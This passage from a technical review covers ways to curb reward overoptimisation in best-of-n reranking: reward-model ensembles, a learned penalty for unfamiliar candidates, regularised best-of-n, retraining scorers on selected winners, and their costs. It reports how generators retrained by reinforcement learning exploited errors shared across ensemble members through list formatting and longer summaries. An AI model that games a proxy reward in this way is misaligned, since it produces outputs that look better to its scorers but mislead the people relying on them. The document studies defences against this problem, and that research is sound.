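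The table shows how often a still larger reward model scored the ensemble's choice higher than an unselected output. The ensemble chose from 64 candidates for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

| Win rate (%) | Summaries, average | Summaries, worst score | Dialogue, average | Dialogue, worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scorer | 85.3 | – | 77.9 | – |
| Five, same pretraining | 87.3 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 78.8 |
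| Five, different pretraining | 90.0 | 88.3 | 81.6 | 79.2 |

Averaging the scores worked better here than taking the lowest one, so being cautious when scorers disagree doesn't always give better results. The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles and may share their errors. PaLM 2, a separate language model, also rated ensembles above single scorers, but its ratings for dialogue didn't differ significantly between types of ensemble.

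Eisenstein and colleagues found the shared errors when they used reinforcement learning to retrain generators against the ensembles. In dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8 per cent in the training data to about 50 per cent. Summaries doubled in length, and those from generators trained for factual accuracy contained fewer numbers. Every member of the ensemble scored these changes as improvements. Disagreement between members tends to indicate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs, but far from the training data all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Reinforcement learning moves the outputs much further than best-of-64 does, so these results don't show how often a reranker would choose such texts.

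Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one shared network with several final layers and takes the lowest of their scores. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other designs, including averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. It cites a comparison in which ensembles with small trainable additions inside the network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles with only separate final layers. This fits the pretraining results, since scorers that share more of their network probably share more of their errors.

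### Penalising the unfamiliar

A single scorer can be made more cautious if the system can detect candidates unlike those it normally scores. Yu, Wu and Block (*From Curiosity to Caution*, ICLR 2026) propose doing this by reversing "curiosity", a technique that rewards a learning agent for reaching situations it predicts badly.

A reward model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. *Caution* trains a second, simpler network, the predictor, to reproduce the numbers from one of these layers. The predictor trains on ordinary answers from the generator, without any labels. It should become accurate on answers of that kind and remain inaccurate on others. If T(x, y) is the reward model's list of numbers for a candidate and P(x, y) is the prediction, the new score is

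r(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

In the experiments, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers per problem, and the OASST reward model scored them. The predictor had trained only on GSM8K problems. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of varied reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any list length, followed by the accuracy with 512 candidates:

| Accuracy (%), peak / 512 candidates | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
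|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the fall in accuracy and raised the peak. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes accuracy as rising steadily with the number of candidates, but its results include this 1.5-point drop. On the other two benchmarks, the system did better when it did not use the reward.

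However, the penalty doesn't measure correctness, and part of its success came from formatting. The prompt asked for the final answer after a special marker. In one example, the reward model ranked 1,000 answers and put a long, wrong one that lacked the marker at the top. The penalty moved it to 996th. A simple format check might have produced some of the same gain.

Predictors that reproduced the reward model's numbers more accurately gave lower peak accuracy, probably because they also predicted unusual answers well and so could no longer detect them. Replacing the reward model's numbers with those of a random network made the penalty much less useful. At the best penalty weight, this lowered accuracy with 512 candidates from 81.0 per cent to 74.9 per cent.

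Yu, Wu and Block also prove a result for a simplified setting. Each candidate is a normally distributed vector with a familiar part v and an unfamiliar part w, at right angles to each other and independent. True quality is a linear function of v alone. The learned reward gets this part right but adds an error e·w. With a perfect measure of the length |w|, the proof works as follows:

1. Subtract λ|w| from the reward, with λ at least |e|. Since e·w can't exceed |e||w|, the penalised score s is never higher than true quality.
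2. Let c be the candidate with the highest s, and o the oracle's choice. The true quality of c is at least s(c), which is at least s(o), and s(o) equals the true quality of o plus e·w_o − λ|w_o|.
3. The oracle's choice depends only on v, so e·w_o averages zero. On average, c therefore falls short of o by at most λ times the average of |w|.

This limit doesn't grow with the list, while the oracle's quality grows roughly as √(2 log n), so the share of the oracle's gain lost to caution shrinks to zero. Best-of-n loses the same share however long the list is, 29 per cent if quality and error have equal variance.

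The guarantee may be useful only for very long lists. If w has one dimension, and quality and error both have a variance of 1, the limit is 0.80, and best-of-n loses more than that only beyond about 200 candidates. If w has ten such dimensions and the error depends on one of them, the limit is 3.1, and best-of-n loses that much only with more than 10²⁰ candidates. Caution may do better than the theorem guarantees. The theorem also concerns noise unrelated to quality, where best-of-n improves with every added candidate, so it doesn't explain how caution prevents the falls in the experiments.

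### When a good candidate is merely unusual

A candidate can be unusual because it is better, as when a proof uses a rare method, but the theory assumes that the unfamiliar part of a candidate has no value. Suppose the weights are 0.2 on the reward and 0.8 on the penalty, with both measured in standard deviations. If the proof's prediction error is 1.5 standard deviations above that of an ordinary answer, its reward must be more than 6 standard deviations higher for it to win.

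This loss is likely to be greatest on hard problems, where most of the generator's answers are wrong and the right ones are rare. If the generator often repeats the same false claim in fluent text, the predictor will also give that text a low penalty, because it has trained on many similar examples.

### Staying close to the generator

*Regularised best-of-n* adds a term that favours candidates typical of the generator. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, tested two such terms. The simpler one is the generator's log-probability, which gives the score

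r(x, y) + β log p(y | x)

This is the reward minus β times the KL divergence of a system that always returns y. For the four invented translations, the system returns B, which has a true quality of 88, for any β between about 0.23 and 0.38. With a smaller β it returns C, the exploit, and with a larger one it returns A, the most probable translation. No value of β makes it return D, the best translation, because D has both a lower proxy score and a lower log-probability than B.

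Long answers make this term hard to use. For one prompt, the negative log-probabilities of 128 answers ranged from 627 to 5,870, with a standard deviation of 1,039. Much of this variation reflects length. Even with a β of 0.0001, it produces a typical difference of 0.1 points, which could be large for some scorers. The generator can also give quite different probabilities to answers that mean the same thing, such as "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it".

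Jinnai and colleagues therefore preferred to add a similarity term to the score, equal to β times the candidate's average similarity to the other candidates. A separate network turns each text into a vector, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. At β = 0 the method is best-of-n, and with a very large β it becomes minimum Bayes risk decoding. Like minimum Bayes risk decoding, it guards against oddities in a single candidate but not against faults that most candidates share. Like caution, it also rejects good candidates that are unusual.

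The method improved on best-of-n mainly when the scorer was poor. In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) tested five scorers on three sets of prompts, with a separate reward model as the judge. The table gives win rates against ordinary best-of-128 for two of the prompt sets and three of the scorers. Rank correlation with the judge measures each scorer's quality.

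| Prompts and scorer | Rank correlation | Log-probability term | Similarity term | Length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, SHP-Large | 0.09 | 46.9% | 62.2% | 54.8% |
| Harmlessness, OASST | 0.37 | 48.2% | 52.1% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness, SHP-Large | 0.38 | 19.9% | 52.4% | 49.9% |
| Helpfulness, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 50.0% | 49.9% | 50.2% |

The log-probability term never won more than half of its comparisons, whichever scorer was used. The similarity term gained most with a scorer so poor that choosing at random also beat best-of-n, 52.7 per cent of the time, and it gained nothing with the strongest scorer. The length term subtracts β divided by the number of tokens, which penalises very short answers, and it did about as well overall as the similarity term. Reward models often favour longer answers, so the length term's results may partly reflect the judge's own length bias.

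Ichihara and colleagues also prove that a randomised version of the log-probability method gives the best average result under the worst scoring errors within a certain range. On one set of prompts, it won only 5 to 28 per cent of comparisons with best-of-n. They suggest that the real errors may have been outside that range. Guarding against the worst possible error can also give worse results when the actual errors are milder.

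### Retraining on the winners

A scorer's errors do harm only when they change which candidate wins. Retraining uses this fact to choose what people should label:

1. Generate long lists of candidates and select the winners with the current scorer.
2. Ask people to compare each winner with an ordinary candidate for the same prompt.
3. Add these comparisons to the original training data and retrain the scorer.
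4. Repeat with the new scorer, which will have different weaknesses.

In the earlier example, one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, so people would have to judge about 100,000 random candidates to find 100 exploits. Among the winners of best-of-100, 9.5 per cent are exploits, so people would need to judge only about 1,050. Among the winners of best-of-1,000, 63 per cent are exploits, and the number falls to about 160. Labelling the winners reduces the number of human judgements but not the computation, because the generator still has to write more than 100,000 candidates in either case.

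It is better to compare a winner with an ordinary candidate than with another winner, because two winners may contain the same exploit, and comparing them would then reveal little about it. Retraining can also teach the scorer that an unusual candidate is good, which caution can't do. But it can't correct a fault that the annotators don't notice, and a new generator may produce different exploits, which would require new labels.

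Some evidence is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of retraining. The reward models of Stiennon and colleagues and of Nakano and colleagues, which were trained partly on best-of-n winners, worked well for reranking, but they might have done so without those examples. A clean test would retrain two scorers on the same number of new comparisons, one using selected candidates and the other using random ones, and have people judge the candidates each scorer picks from long lists. Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles would still help a scorer that developers regularly retrain on new human judgements.

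### What each approach costs

| Approach | Extra computation | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | Training five scorers and running all of them on every candidate; five pretraining runs for the more varied kind | None for training |
| Caution | Training one predictor; roughly one more scoring pass per candidate | None for the predictor; some to set λ |
| Similarity term | One vector per candidate and the comparisons between them | Some to set β; ten prompts were enough in one test |
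| Retraining on winners | Generating long lists and retraining the scorer in each round; none in use | New human comparisons in each round |

With cosine similarity, the computation for the similarity term can grow linearly with the list length, rather than with its square as Jinnai and colleagues describe. The system can scale every candidate's vector to length 1, average the scaled vectors, and take the dot product of each one with that average, which gives the same result as comparing every pair. The log-probability term takes even less computation because the generator has already calculated it.

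Whether an ensemble is worth the extra computation depends on how much computation scoring takes compared with generation. If scoring a candidate takes a tenth as much as writing it, one scorer with 100 candidates uses as much computation as five scorers with 73. In the noise model with ρ = 0.5, the ensemble still does better, with a true quality of 1.89 against 1.77. If scoring takes as much computation as writing, five scorers can handle only 33 candidates with the computation that one scorer uses for 100, and the ensemble's true quality falls to 1.65. Retraining requires human comparisons, which are expensive to collect, but the retrained scorer takes no more computation to run, so retraining becomes better value the more prompts the system handles.
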